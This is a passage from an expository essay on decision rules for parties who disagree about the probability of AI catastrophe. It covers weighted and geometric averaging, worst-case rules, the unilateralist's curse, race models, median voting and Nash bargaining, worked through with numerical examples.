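Before the test, A put the probability of a flag at 0.002 × 0.9 + 0.998 × 0.2, or about 20.1%. B put it at 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 34%. A and B started with equal weights, so B's new weight is 0.34/(0.34 + 0.201), or about 63%. The new average is 0.37 × 0.9% + 0.63 × 53%, or about 34%. A clear result would have lowered B's weight to 45%.

Dietrich's theorem does not exclude this rule, because his groups consider only their members' current preferences. A group with shifting weights must also keep track of how well each party predicted earlier observations. The geometric average for A and B also shifts weight in this way. A flag raises B's implied weight from about 10% to 16%, giving a geometric average of 9.2%. So as long as A and B disagree only about catastrophe and agree about the test, geometric averaging satisfies both the unanimity condition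 and the updating condition.

The rule also limits exaggeration somewhat, provided that test results arrive, because an exaggerator risks a lower weight. If B announced 60% instead of 20%, B would be predicting a flag with 62% probability. B's weight would then rise to 75% after a flag but fall to 32% after a clear result.

When the parties also have different values, the shifting weights settle bets between them. Critch and Russell imagine that Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour, but if the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 27, compared with 20 from an equal split. No robot that keeps fixed weights on their utilities can give them both 27.

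### Whether the losing party would stay

Alice and Bob both like the policy before they see the cake, but afterwards one of them has nothing and would want to renegotiate. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such contracts work only if the parties are still willing to honor them once the bets are settled. They also assume that the parties know each other's beliefs from the start and no longer wish to revise their own in response.

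Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested the rule in a small simulation. A program moved across a grid representing a frozen lake on behalf of two principals, each of whom wanted it to reach a different square. Principal 1 believed that every move would go as intended, while Principal 2 believed that moves would slip 20% of the time. In the first run, no moves slipped. The program headed towards Principal 2's square, but after eight successful moves it turned towards Principal 1's. Principal 2's beliefs gave eight successes in a row a probability of only about 17%. In the second run, the first move slipped. Principal 1 had considered that impossible, so its weight immediately fell to zero and the program went to Principal 2's square.

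At each step, Desai and colleagues also ran 100 simulations to estimate the reward the losing principal would still expect under its own beliefs. In the first run, Principal 2's expected reward stayed high until the program turned, then fell sharply. In the second, Principal 1's collapsed after one move. A real party might be tempted to quit at these points, but the simulated principals could not. The experiment therefore confirms how the weights move but does not test whether people would tolerate the shift. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), which accepted the paper, wrote that it should have more experiments.

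A and B share values, so they have less reason to quit than Alice and Bob. After a flag, A has less influence on the group's probability, but the group still pursues what A wants. A would still believe that the flag was probably a false alarm and would value proceeding at 0.82. In A's view, the group would be giving that up because of bad luck that A had expected one time in five. A could reasonably ask to return to equal weights, though the group would still hold back at the resulting probability of 27%.

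Critch has reservations about the rule. In an interview with Filan (2020), he called the result "not normative" and said that it sets cooperation against fairness. People may join an arrangement because of false beliefs and then gradually lose influence as evidence contradicts those beliefs. He worried that someone might apply the formula and leave unwitting participants badly off. He also pointed out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), the first version of the work, that a plan which serves one party and ignores the other is efficient too. The theorem does not fix the starting weights or account for what each party could get by refusing. This matters for the case he had most in mind, two nations that might share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build their own, because a nation whose weight was falling could leave and start building.

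The rule helps most when informative observations arrive early, but a catastrophe may come without them. If A and B expect everything to look the same beforehand whether or not a catastrophe is coming, they give each observation the same probability, and the weights don't change until the outcome. A safe outcome would then lower B's weight from 50% to 44%, while a catastrophe would raise it to 99%, when it might be too late to matter. If the group holds back, it never sees the outcome. So parties who expect little warning should not accept poor starting weights in the hope that evidence will correct them.

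### A peer's opinion as evidence

A and B have learned from the test but not yet from each other. B's 20% may be evidence for A if B knows something that A does not. Weber notes that, on the standard interpretation of the equal weight view, A should adopt the arithmetic mean, here 10.1%. A Bayesian would instead ask how likely B would be to say "20%" if the system were dangerous, and how likely if it were safe. To reach 10.1%, A would have to think B about 56 times as likely to say "20%" about a dangerous system as about a safe one. To reach the same figure, B would have to think A about 2.2 times as likely to say "0.2%" about a safe system as about a dangerous one.

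A and B might hold those views of each other, so a single average can agree with Bayesian updating. A standing policy of averaging is harder to justify. A Bayesian's current credence must equal the credence they expect, on average, to hold after the next piece of evidence. If A plans to move halfway to whatever figure B announces, A must therefore expect that figure to average 0.2%, which is A's own credence. But if A already knows that B tends to worry more, A expects a higher figure. A then expects to become more worried after hearing from B, and a consistent Bayesian with that expectation would raise their credence at once.

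In *Learning from others*, Bradley (2017) argued more broadly that when a Bayesian should defer wholly or partly to experts, linear averaging is suitable only in trivial cases. Critics have since found a mathematical error that invalidates his main result. The argument from A's expectations does not depend on that result, but it rules out fewer cases.

Averaging also goes wrong when the parties agree. Suppose A and B both start at 1%, and each then sees a different piece of evidence that raises their credence to 4%. Any average is 4%, which is below the threshold, so the group proceeds. But each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by about 4.1. If the two pieces are independent given the true state, together they raise the probability to about 15%, so the group should hold back.

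In *Updating on the Credences of Others*, Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) give the name synergy to this effect, in which two opinions that support each other can justify a credence higher than either. They argue that a rule for combining opinions is defective if it cannot produce synergy. Linear averaging cannot, because the average always stays within the range of the parties' opinions. The simplest rule they propose multiplies the parties' odds. Like geometric averaging, it gives the same result whether the parties combine their credences before or after they update on new evidence.

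This simple rule can mislead for rare events because it treats even odds as the neutral starting point. Two credences of 4% then both count as evidence of safety and combine to about 0.17%. That is right if A and B both started at 50% and separate evidence brought each down to 4%. If they both started at 1%, they must divide the product by the starting odds, which gives the 15%. In their actual disagreement, multiplying odds of 1 to 499 by odds of 1 to 4 gives a probability of about 0.05%, which is lower than either party's. If they shared a starting point of 1%, dividing by those starting odds gives 4.7%, just below the threshold.

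*Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) describes a case in which multiplication works well. It builds on Dietrich's 2010 result that multiplying opinions about an objective chance in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own. In Aumann's coin example, two people have each privately seen heads. If they multiply the weights they now give to each possible bias, and rescale, they put the chance of heads on the next toss at 3/4, the same answer as if they had compared tosses.

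If both people had watched the same toss, multiplying would count it twice, and they should stay at 2/3. A and B risk the same double counting if their estimates draw on some of the same reports. Before either can use the other's estimate as evidence, they need to know how much of their evidence overlaps and what probability each started from.

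## Letting the most cautious or the most confident party decide

Every average needs weights, and A and B may not agree on how to set them. A group can avoid weights by basing each decision on one member's credence. A cautious group will use the credence of the member who is most pessimistic about the proposed option. If any member can act alone, the decision will instead depend on the most optimistic member's credence.

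### The worst-case rule

Crès, Gilboa and Vieille (2010), in *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions*, imagine an investor considering a share in a business that will fail if the globe warms by three or four degrees. The experts she consults adopt her utilities but disagree about how likely such warming is, so she may wonder why she should trust any single probability. The worst-case rule, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, lets her decide without relying on one. She works out each option's expected value under every expert's credences and judges the option by the lowest result.

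Proceeding is worth 0.96 to A and −3.0 to B, so the worst-case rule values it at −3.0. Holding back is worth 0 to both, so the group holds back. It would do the same if 99 members shared A's credence of 0.2% and only one shared B's. As long as holding back is certain to bring 0, one member with a credence above the 5% threshold is enough to make the group hold back. Crès and colleagues consider this "a little extreme". The range of expert estimates is 10% to 40% whether nine experts put an event's probability at 40% and one puts it at 10%, or nine put it at 10% and one at 40%.

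The member who values an option least is not always the one who thinks catastrophe most likely. Suppose an outsider runs the project anyway, and A and B can buy the insurance contract from the earlier example, which costs 1.2 if the project is safe and pays 18 after a catastrophe. B values the contract at 2.64 and A at −1.16, so the group refuses it. The group has then rejected the project because B thinks catastrophe is too likely, and rejected insurance against that catastrophe because A thinks it is too unlikely.

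Only a probability between 5% and 6.25% would justify both refusals, and neither party's estimate falls in that range. But the rule protects the group from the sure loss it suffered when it switched between A's credence and B's. Every member approves of whatever the group accepts, so its purchases can't add up to a package that everyone dislikes. The group can still miss a sure gain. Crès and colleagues describe two experts, each certain of a different state, and two bets, one paying 1 in each state. The worst-case rule values each bet at 0, although the two together are certain to pay 1.

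### A range of weights

Crès and colleagues soften the worst-case rule by letting the decision maker use a range of weights. She calculates the expected value under every linear average that the range allows and takes the lowest. This is ordinary linear averaging if the range contains only one set of weights, and the worst-case rule if it contains all of them.

If A and B agree that B's weight should be somewhere between 10% and 40%, the lowest value of proceeding is −0.62, at 40%, so they hold back. If the range stops at 20%, the lowest value is 0.17 and they proceed. Only the top of the range matters for this decision, and they proceed if it is below the critical weight of 24%, which is the same as under linear averaging. A and B may find a range easier to agree on than an exact weight, but they will still argue about its upper limit.

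The argument for this rule rests on a stronger version of the unanimity condition. If every expert values one act at least as highly as some weighted average of the values they put on several other acts, the decision maker must do the same. Crès and colleagues prove that a decision maker who uses worst-case reasoning meets this condition exactly when she uses a range of weights on the experts. *Unanimity and the aggregation of multiple prior opinions* (Hill, 2012) shows that the same rule is the only one that satisfies the ordinary unanimity condition when the group's valuation of an act must depend only on the experts' valuations of that act.

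A range of weights, like linear averaging, can give different answers depending on whether the group averages before or after it updates. Yang (2024) argues in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* that the order should often matter. In his example, Alice gives a 90% chance to no disease outbreak and 10% to a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. Both then learn that there is an outbreak. Alice is now certain it is mild and Bob is still certain it is severe, so an equal average of their new opinions gives each possibility 50%. But Alice had thought an outbreak unlikely, which is a reason to trust her less. Averaging their original opinions and then updating takes this into account and gives a severe outbreak 91%.

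Yang therefore limits the requirement that the order not matter to cases where the experts already agreed about every state that the evidence rules out. Together with unanimity and a similar condition on changes in the experts' opinions, this weaker requirement leads to a range of weights for groups that dislike uncertain probabilities, and to linear averaging for groups that satisfy one of Savage's standard conditions. Dietrich's argument for geometric averaging relied on the stronger requirement.

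### Disagreement as a reason for caution

The worst-case rule ignores disagreement between parties who agree on the expected value. In *Disagreement Aversion*, Bommier, Fabre and colleagues (2022) argue that a cautious decision maker should sometimes take such disagreement into account. They describe a chief executive considering a project that will return −10, 0 or +10. One expert is certain that it will return 0. The other gives −10 and +10 a 50% chance each. Both put its expected value at 0, so the worst-case rule makes the executive indifferent between the project and doing nothing. But the first expert may be right that the project cannot make a profit, and the second may be right that it could well make a loss, in which case the project is worse than either expert thinks.

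Bommier and colleagues call a decision maker disagreement-averse if she prefers a sure amount to an act whenever the experts disagree about the chances of the act's payoffs and none of them values it above that amount. This conflicts with the unanimity condition. Both experts value the project at exactly 0, so unanimity requires the executive to be indifferent between accepting and refusing it, but disagreement aversion requires her to refuse because the experts disagree about the chances of its payoffs.

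Their alternative combines the experts' probabilities separately for each level of return. The first expert gives a 100% chance of a return of at least 0, and the second gives 50%. For a return of at least +10, they give 0% and 50%. If the executive takes the lower probability each time, she has an even chance of −10 or 0, which is an expected return of −5. A less cautious executive would choose probabilities between the lower one and the average of the two.

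For A and B, taking the lower figures again gives −3.0, because their project has only two possible payoffs. C and D, who disagreed only about two normal states, may also accept the act they both wanted. They agree that it has a 99% chance of yielding 1 and a 1% chance of losing 75, so an aversion to disagreement about payoffs gives them no reason to reject it.

Bommier and colleagues accept that unanimity seems natural if one of the experts is sure to be right. The case for disagreement aversion, with its extra caution, is stronger if the disagreement suggests that none of them understands the problem. In their examples on climate policy and saving, greater aversion to uncertainty in models that combine expected values has the odd effect of reducing mitigation and saving, which their own approach avoids. Hill's *Confidence, aggregation and decision* (2026) addresses spurious unanimity differently,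 by combining the experts' confidence in their beliefs as well as the beliefs themselves.

### Handling AI risk without a single probability

If nobody understands a risk well, asking each expert for one probability may hide how little they know. Lohn (2026) makes this criticism of the usual question about AI catastrophe in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He proposes two other measures from evidence theory. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

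Lohn illustrates Belief and Plausibility with a die. Someone has seen three of its six faces, one with a star and two blank. The Belief that a star will come up is 1/6, because only one face is known to have a star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen faces might all have stars too. The gap between the two measures ignorance. A person asked for a probability might reasonably say 1/3, the share of stars among the faces seen.

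Lohn recommends that policymakers continue to ask experts for probabilities, but also ask them to rate separately the strength of the evidence for and against a catastrophe. A and B could use the answers to find where they disagree. Suppose both put the evidence for catastrophe at 0.05%, but A puts the evidence against it at 24.95% and B puts it at 0.2%, with both attributing the rest to ignorance. Lohn calculates a probability by dividing the evidence for catastrophe by the total evidence, which gives 0.2% for A and 20% for B. The hundredfold gap would come entirely from their different estimates of the evidence against catastrophe, so they could concentrate on that.

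Plausibility is about 75% for A and 99.8% for B, so the 5% threshold lies between Belief and Plausibility for both. They would proceed if they acted on Belief and hold back if they acted on Plausibility, and Lohn offers no rule for choosing between the two. Acting on Plausibility resembles the worst-case rule and would lead a group to refuse almost any dangerous-sounding project it knew little about.

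Combining experts' estimates brings back the earlier difficulties. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining weight in each estimate represents ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If it represents evidence of safety, the result depends on how the analyst treats the 29% of the combined weight where the experts conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales, which gives a Belief of 4.2%, lower than either expert's. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn calls these varied results an important shortcoming. The extra questions seem more useful for finding where experts disagree than for deciding what to do.

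### Unanimous consent and the status quo

A group that has only a range of probabilities can also decline to rank some options. Crès and colleagues mention that Truman Bewley studied preferences of this kind. Under his rule, one option is better than another only if its expected value is higher at every probability in the range. If neither is better, the decision maker keeps the status quo. For a group, any change therefore needs unanimous consent.

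If the status quo is to hold back, B can block the project. If the project is already running, A can block its closure, because A expects a loss of 0.96 from closing it. The parties' credences and utilities are the same in both cases, but the group holds back in the first and continues in the second. The worst-case rule would stop a running project as readily as it would refuse a new one.

The worst-case rule also depends on whether holding back is safe. Suppose the project would remove a separate danger that would also cause a loss of 19, and that A puts the probability of this danger at 20% and B at 0.2%. Holding back is now worth −3.8 to A and −0.04 to B. Its worst case, −3.8, is lower than the −3.0 for proceeding, so the group proceeds. Neither party is simply the cautious one any more, because each fears a different catastrophe. Under the consent rule, the group keeps whichever option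 is the status quo.

Parties who agree to require consent may disagree about what the status quo is. In a long research programme, the status quo could mean that nobody builds the next system, or that work continues at its usual pace. A party can also change the status quo by starting the project before the parties meet, after which it can veto any proposal to stop.

### When anyone can act alone

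If A doesn't need B's consent, A will proceed. The group has no formal rule, but in effect it acts on the lowest probability of catastrophe that any member assigns, much as it would act on the highest under the worst-case rule. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) shows that this leads to too many harmful actions even if everyone wants the same thing and nobody's judgment is biased.

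Suppose N parties independently judge a harmful project, and each has a probability p of mistaking it for a good one. The probability that they all judge it correctly is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the probability that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With five parties and p = 10%, this is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, and with twenty it is 88%. The effect is like the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

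Bostrom and colleagues give some real cases. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia, imported one or two dozen rabbits, expecting little harm. Many others could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. In the 1970s the staff of the *Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which only four governments are thought to have known. The staff believed secrecy did more harm than publication would. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge that decision.

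The same thing happens in reverse if any one party can block a project, as when every signatory must ratify a treaty. The table compares several rules for five independent parties, each of whom misjudges any project, good or harmful, 10% of the time. The last column assumes that half of the projects are good, with a value of 1 each, and half are harmful, with a value of −19 each.

| Who must approve | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project blocked | Average value per project |
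|---|---|---|---|
| Any one party | 41% | 0.001% | −3.39 |
| One party chosen in advance | 10% | 10% | −0.50 |
| Three of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.41 |
| Four of the five | 0.05% | 8.1% | 0.45 |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% | 0.30 |

A simple majority is a better rule here than requiring everyone's approval, even though the harm is 19 times the gain. Unanimity prevents almost every disaster, but a majority prevents nearly as many and blocks far fewer good projects. Requiring four votes out of five works slightly better still. If the harm were much more than 19 times the gain, unanimity would be the best of the three.

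### Three ways to conform

Bostrom and colleagues propose that anyone who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by just enough to remove the group's bias. They call this the principle of conformity and suggest three ways of following it.

The parties can first share their data and reasoning. This is ideal where it works, but the parties may not know of each other, and sometimes sharing the information is itself the dangerous act. Even fully briefed people often still disagree.

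Parties can also correct their own estimates, as sensible bidders do when they bid less than they think an item is worth. A party asks what it should believe if it turns out to be the only one in favour. Suppose one of the five parties in the table starts out thinking a project is equally likely to be good or harmful. Its own favourable judgment raises the probability that the project is good to 90%. If the other four have all judged the project harmful, that probability falls to about 0.14%. In the paper's own model, estimates vary by degree, so parties can demand a higher estimated value before they act. A lone agent should act on any value above zero. With two agents the best threshold is 0.54 times the typical error in an estimate, and with four it is about equal to that error.

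This correction treats an optimistic estimate as a probable error. If A's estimate of 0.2% comes from a noisy reading of evidence the others have also read, being the lowest of many estimates is a sign that it is too low. Being the lowest is a weaker sign of error if A differs from the others only in its prior.

The third way lets parties keep their own beliefs but leaves the group to decide whether to act on them. They might follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or, if they can't communicate, each imagine how such a vote would go. Even an arbitrary rule that only the tallest person may decide would remove the bias towards action. In simulations with five agents, this rule did nearly as well as the corrected thresholds, and majority voting came close to what all-knowing agents would achieve. A real group would have little reason to accept the tallest person's judgment, but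 people already accept majority votes in many settings.

### Objections to conformity

Much of what people now regard as progress began with someone who ignored majority opinion. Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle seems to have the embarrassing implication that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, or that humanity may have been lucky. People in the past may also have been too deferential, in which case the curse partly corrected that bias. If the bias has faded, as they think it may have in science, conformity is more useful now than it was in Galileo's time. If it hasn't, removing the curse alone could make matters worse.

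Conformity can also protect powerful groups. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War, and most of the people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. If only those people had a vote, following the principle would have meant keeping quiet. Bostrom and colleagues answer that the vote could include outsiders, such as the American public. But then someone must decide who counts. A vote limited to those able to act excludes anyone who thought the project too dangerous and so never developed the ability. Including everyone affected would avoid this, but the group would be much harder to define. It is also unclear whether a party that intends to go ahead whatever the result should have a vote.

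The 41% figure holds only if the parties err independently. If all five rely on the same report, they are right or wrong together, and a harmful project goes ahead 10% of the time under every rule in the table. If three of the five follow the same adviser, their bloc decides every vote, and the majority is wrong 10% of the time instead of 0.9%. A party in the minority could fairly say that the three votes reflect one opinion. The case for deferring to a majority therefore depends on how independently its members reached their views.

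Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks institutions already deal with many such cases. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch them. Markets also benefit from entrepreneurs who back ideas that most people consider worthless. He thinks the curse matters most for small chances of extreme harm, for poorly regulated fields and for new technologies, where institutions have had little chance to learn from mistakes. He gives future AI as an example of all three.

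### A race between parties who disagree about safety

Developers of a new technology often compete for a prize, so they don't fully share values. Each must decide how careful to be as well as whether to proceed. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models such a race. Each player buys computing power and divides it between performance, which raises the chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that would hurt everyone. The players may disagree about how much safety a given amount of computing power provides, and each knows what the others believe.

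In one version of the model, every player can cause a disaster, and the overall chance of safety is the product of the players' individual chances. If one player is 99% safe and the other 80%, the overall chance is about 79%, and no effort by the careful player can raise it above 80%. In another version, only the winner can cause a disaster. If the same two players are equally likely to win, the chance of safety is 89.5%, and it rises if the careful player becomes more likely to win.

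Jensen and colleagues study a race in which an outsider can subsidise one of the players, who disagree about how expensive safety is. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the players' beliefs are far enough apart, subsidising the player who thinks safety is more expensive makes the race safer than giving the same subsidy to its rival. If their beliefs are closer together, subsidising the rival may be better. The first result does not hold if every player can cause a disaster. A related case, in which the players disagree about how bad a disaster would be, suggests why helping the rival can be less safe. In that case, subsidising the more worried player can lead the other to cut corners to keep up.

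The model is too complex to solve by algebra, so these claims rest on numerical solutions for selected values, not proofs. They still give reason to doubt that strengthening the more worried party can reliably replace an agreement.

### Majority votes and exaggerated reports

If the parties share a decision threshold, here 5%, and agree to be bound by a majority vote, they don't need to combine their probabilities. Each party votes to proceed if it puts the probability of catastrophe below 5%. With an odd number of voters, a majority votes to proceed exactly when the median probability is below 5%.

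The median and the mean can lead to different decisions even if everyone is honest. If five members have credences of 0.2%, 1%, 3%, 20% and 40%, the median is 3%, so the group proceeds, but the mean is 12.8%, well above the threshold. Surveys of AI risk often report both figures because a few high answers can raise the mean greatly.

However, members may misreport their credences if the reports affect the decision. Suppose the five credences are 0.2%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 12%. The mean is 3.6%, which is below the 5% threshold, so a group that acts on the mean proceeds. The member at 12% wants to hold back and can get its way by announcing 30%, which raises the mean to 7.2%. Even if the other four all announced zero in response, the mean would still be 6%. In any group of fewer than 20 equally weighted members, one member can bring the mean above 5% by announcing 100%. If members are willing to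 exaggerate, linear averaging at this threshold gives the most worried member a veto, as the worst-case rule does.

Under geometric averaging, the member whose estimate is 12% would have to announce about 97% to stop the project, and any of the others could cancel this by announcing a probability very close to zero. The result would then depend on who was willing to make the more extreme claim.

Members can't shift the median in their favor by exaggerating. The member at 12% is already above the median of 2%, so announcing 30% or even 100% leaves the median where it was. That member could move it only by announcing less than 2%, which would lower it. A member below the median can't pull it down by announcing an even lower figure, and the member at the median already gets the decision it wants. No member can do better by misreporting, whatever the others say, although members could still gain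 by persuading or bribing someone else to report a different figure.

This also works if the pilot from the earlier example is an option. A member's first choice is to proceed if its credence is below about 3.6%, to run the pilot if its credence is between about 3.6% and 11.8%, and to hold back if its credence is higher. No member ranks the pilot last, so the median member's first choice would still win a majority against either of the other options.

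Exaggeration has little effect on the median because the median ignores how far the other credences are from the middle, but that distance may be informative. If 51 members put the probability of catastrophe at 4% and 49 put it at 90%, the median is 4% and the group proceeds, even if the 49 know something that the others don't.

Medians can also be inconsistent. Suppose one of three members gives an accident a 10% probability and sabotage zero, the second gives the reverse, and the third gives both zero. The median for each kind of catastrophe is zero, but the median for catastrophe as a whole is 10%. The group would therefore find no danger if it voted on each kind separately, but would stop the project if it voted on the overall risk. Taking the median of the members' expected values for each act, which Yang gives as an example of an acceptable rule, avoids this problem.

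A and B cannot use a majority vote, because they would tie. Treating the midpoint of their two credences as the median is the same as linear averaging, so each would again have an incentive to exaggerate. They could bring in a third assessor, whose credence would be the median if it fell between theirs. The group would proceed if the assessor said 3% and hold back if the assessor said 8%, so each party would want to choose someone likely to agree with it. They are more likely to settle on an assessor if neither can predict what that person will say. If they can't settle on anyone, the outcome depends on what each can do without the other's agreement.

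## Bargains each party can accept

A and B don't have to agree on a probability if they can find a plan that both prefer to the default outcome, which is what happens if they reach no agreement. They may still fail to carry out the plan, because each may expect to do better if only the other keeps to it. A puzzle about two doctors shows how this happens even when everyone wants the same thing.

### The epistemic prisoner's dilemma

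A blogger writing as MBlume described the puzzle in *The Epistemic Prisoner's Dilemma* (2009). Two doctors are fighting an epidemic in a village, and both want to save as many patients as possible. One is more than 99% sure that the disease is malaria, and the other is equally sure that it is bird flu. They have no medicine. A benefactor takes them into separate rooms and offers the first doctor either 5,000 doses of malaria medicine or 10,000 doses of bird flu medicine. The second can have either 5,000 doses of bird flu medicine or 10,000 doses of malaria medicine. All the medicine they choose goes to the village.

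| First doctor takes | Second doctor takes | Malaria doses | Bird flu doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 malaria | 5,000 bird flu | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 5,000 malaria | 10,000 malaria | 15,000 | 0 |
| 10,000 bird flu | 5,000 bird flu | 0 | 15,000 |
| 10,000 bird flu | 10,000 malaria | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The first doctor expects only the malaria doses to save anyone. If this doctor is exactly 99% confident that the disease is malaria, taking the malaria medicine adds 4,950 useful doses on average and taking the bird flu medicine adds 100, whatever the other doctor does. The second doctor reasons the same way about bird flu, so the village gets 5,000 doses of each medicine. If each doctor had taken the medicine they expected to be useless, the village would have had 10,000 doses of each, twice as many useful doses whichever disease it was.

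In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, too, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. But an ordinary defector gains at the other player's expense, while a doctor who defects by taking the 5,000 doses believes this also helps the other doctor, and expects to be thanked once the truth is known. Loyalty to a colleague therefore gives the doctors little reason to cooperate.

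Only a doctor who is more than two-thirds sure of the diagnosis would feel this temptation. One who gave the colleague's opinion equal weight would be only 50% sure and would gladly take the 10,000 doses. MBlume thinks the doctors should first share their evidence and try to reach a joint estimate. If that estimate favoured one disease by more than two to one, they should take 15,000 doses of the medicine for it. The dilemma applies to doctors who have tried this and still disagree.

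### Cooperating with someone who seems irrational

MBlume argues that the doctors should at least agree that both cooperating is better than both defecting. They can see this without settling the diagnosis, and so could an adviser who knew no medicine. Some commenters replied that neither doctor chooses for both. Each controls one box, and by their own estimate one box will probably save 5,000 people and the other nobody. One commenter would persuade the other doctor to cooperate and then defect, to get 15,000 useful doses.

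This reply is hard to fault if the two choices are independent. Another reader calculated that a doctor who is almost certain of the diagnosis should cooperate if doing so makes the colleague at least 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate. A binding promise could create such a link between their choices. So could repetition, since cooperating for three rounds brings 30,000 useful doses, while a doctor who defects first and then meets defection gets 25,000. Without either, the link must come from similar reasoning, which makes one doctor's decision to cooperate evidence that the other will do the same.

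That argument weakens when one party thinks the other is plainly irrational. A reader imagined an atheist playing against a young-earth creationist, who believes the earth is only a few thousand years old. The atheist chooses whether each of them is paid $5,000 if the earth is old or $10,000 if it is young. The creationist chooses between $5,000 each if it is young and $10,000 each if it is old. To cooperate, the atheist must bet on a claim that seems absurd and trust a partner whose reasoning seems defective. But someone who is wrong about geology may still understand an argument about payoffs. The reader thought they could probably persuade a creationist to cooperate in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, but was less sure about a game that depended on the age of the earth.

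A party may also be wrong to judge the other irrational. Another reader described how both doctors could have reasoned correctly. Each has unusually strong evidence for a different diagnosis and, by bad luck, strong but misleading evidence that the other is incompetent. Each therefore learns almost nothing from the other's disagreement, and both remain about 99.5% sure.

If a doctor has already considered all this and their choice has no effect on the colleague's, none of it gives them a reason to cooperate in a single round. The doctors need some way to make one's choice depend on the other's. A and B already have such a way when neither can act alone, because they must then choose a single plan together.

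### Adding safeguards to the choice

So far, A and B have had little to bargain about. B expects to lose 3 by proceeding, so B would reject even a small chance of it. Now suppose they could proceed with safeguards that cut the probability of catastrophe tenfold and cost 0.3 whatever happens. If p is the probability of catastrophe without safeguards, this plan has an expected value of

1 − 20(p/10) − 0.3 = 0.7 − 2p.

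A values going ahead with safeguards at 0.70 and B values it at 0.30, so both prefer it to holding back. A still considers the safeguards a waste because, by A's estimate, they give up 0.3 in value to prevent an expected loss of only 0.036. B estimates the prevented loss at 3.6.

Safeguards are the best of the three options at any probability from about 1.7% to 35%. That range includes both the linear average of 10.1% and the geometric average of 2.2%, so A and B no longer need to decide which average to use. But they may not always find such an option. If the safeguards cost more than 0.6, B would rather hold back.

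### Nash bargaining

John Nash proposed a rule in 1950 for choosing among plans that all parties prefer to the default outcome. A party's gain from a plan is the plan's value to them minus the default's value to them, and the Nash bargain is the plan with the largest product of gains. *Multi-Bayesian Statistical Decision Theory* (Weerahandi and Zidek, 1981) applies the rule to groups of Bayesians, who may have different values, different credences or both. It includes "no action" among the options, so nobody has to accept a plan they expect to make them worse off.

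Nash derived his rule from four conditions. No available plan may be better for everyone than the chosen one. If the parties' positions are symmetric, they must gain equally. The choice must stay the same if one party measures utility in different units, or if a plan that the parties would not have chosen is removed. Later work supports the rule by showing that it also predicts the outcome when two parties take turns making offers in quick succession.

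If the default is to hold back, the safeguards give A a gain of 0.696 and B a gain of 0.30, for a product of 0.209. Adding any chance of proceeding without safeguards would lower the product, because it would help A a little but hurt B much more, so the rule selects the safeguards.

*Bargaining over Treatment Choice under Disagreement* (Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo, 2021) models experts who, like A and B, share the same utilities but hold different beliefs. It proves that the Nash bargain is also the best plan for someone whose credence is a particular linear average of the experts' credences. Each expert's weight in this average is inversely proportional to the gain they expect from the bargain. B expects a smaller gain than A, so B gets a weight of about 70%, and the average is 14.0%. The most pessimistic expert gets the most weight, so the bargain tends to be cautious.

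Some Nash bargains are lotteries. Weerahandi and Zidek describe two statisticians who must agree on an estimate of an unknown quantity. One is fairly sure it is near 0, and the other is fairly sure it is near 100. Neither would believe an estimate of 50. Under the Nash bargain, they instead toss a coin to choose between a figure near 0 and a figure near 100.

Weerahandi and Zidek also report an objection to ignoring the units of utility. Suppose two people must divide 100 chips, which one can exchange for $1 each and the other for $99 each. Nash's rule splits the chips equally, so one person gets $50 and the other gets $4,950. A and B share a scale of value, so they could reasonably use a rule that compares their gains directly. The choice of rule hardly affects their decision. The best-known alternative to Nash's rule, proposed by Kalai and Smorodinsky, selects the safeguards with a probability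 of 99.7%. Changing the default outcome has a much larger effect.

### When A can proceed alone

If A doesn't need B's consent, the default is that A proceeds, which A values at 0.96 and B at −3.0. Agreeing to safeguards would raise the value by 3.3 in B's estimate but lower it by 0.26 in A's, so A has no reason to accept.

In practice, A may be unsure whether it could proceed alone, perhaps because a regulator might stop it. The table covers the case where A and B agree on the chance that A could proceed alone, and where the project would not go ahead if A could not.

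| Chance that A could proceed alone | Value of default to A | Value of default to B | Nash bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | Safeguards |
| 50% | 0.48 | −1.5 | Safeguards |
| 80% | 0.77 | −2.4 | Lottery: 45% safeguards, 55% no safeguards |
| 100% | 0.96 | −3.0 | Proceed without safeguards |

Nash's rule selects the safeguards outright when A's chance is below 56%. At 80%, the lottery is worth 0.84 to A and −1.5 to B. B expects to lose from the plan but accepts it because the default is even worse.

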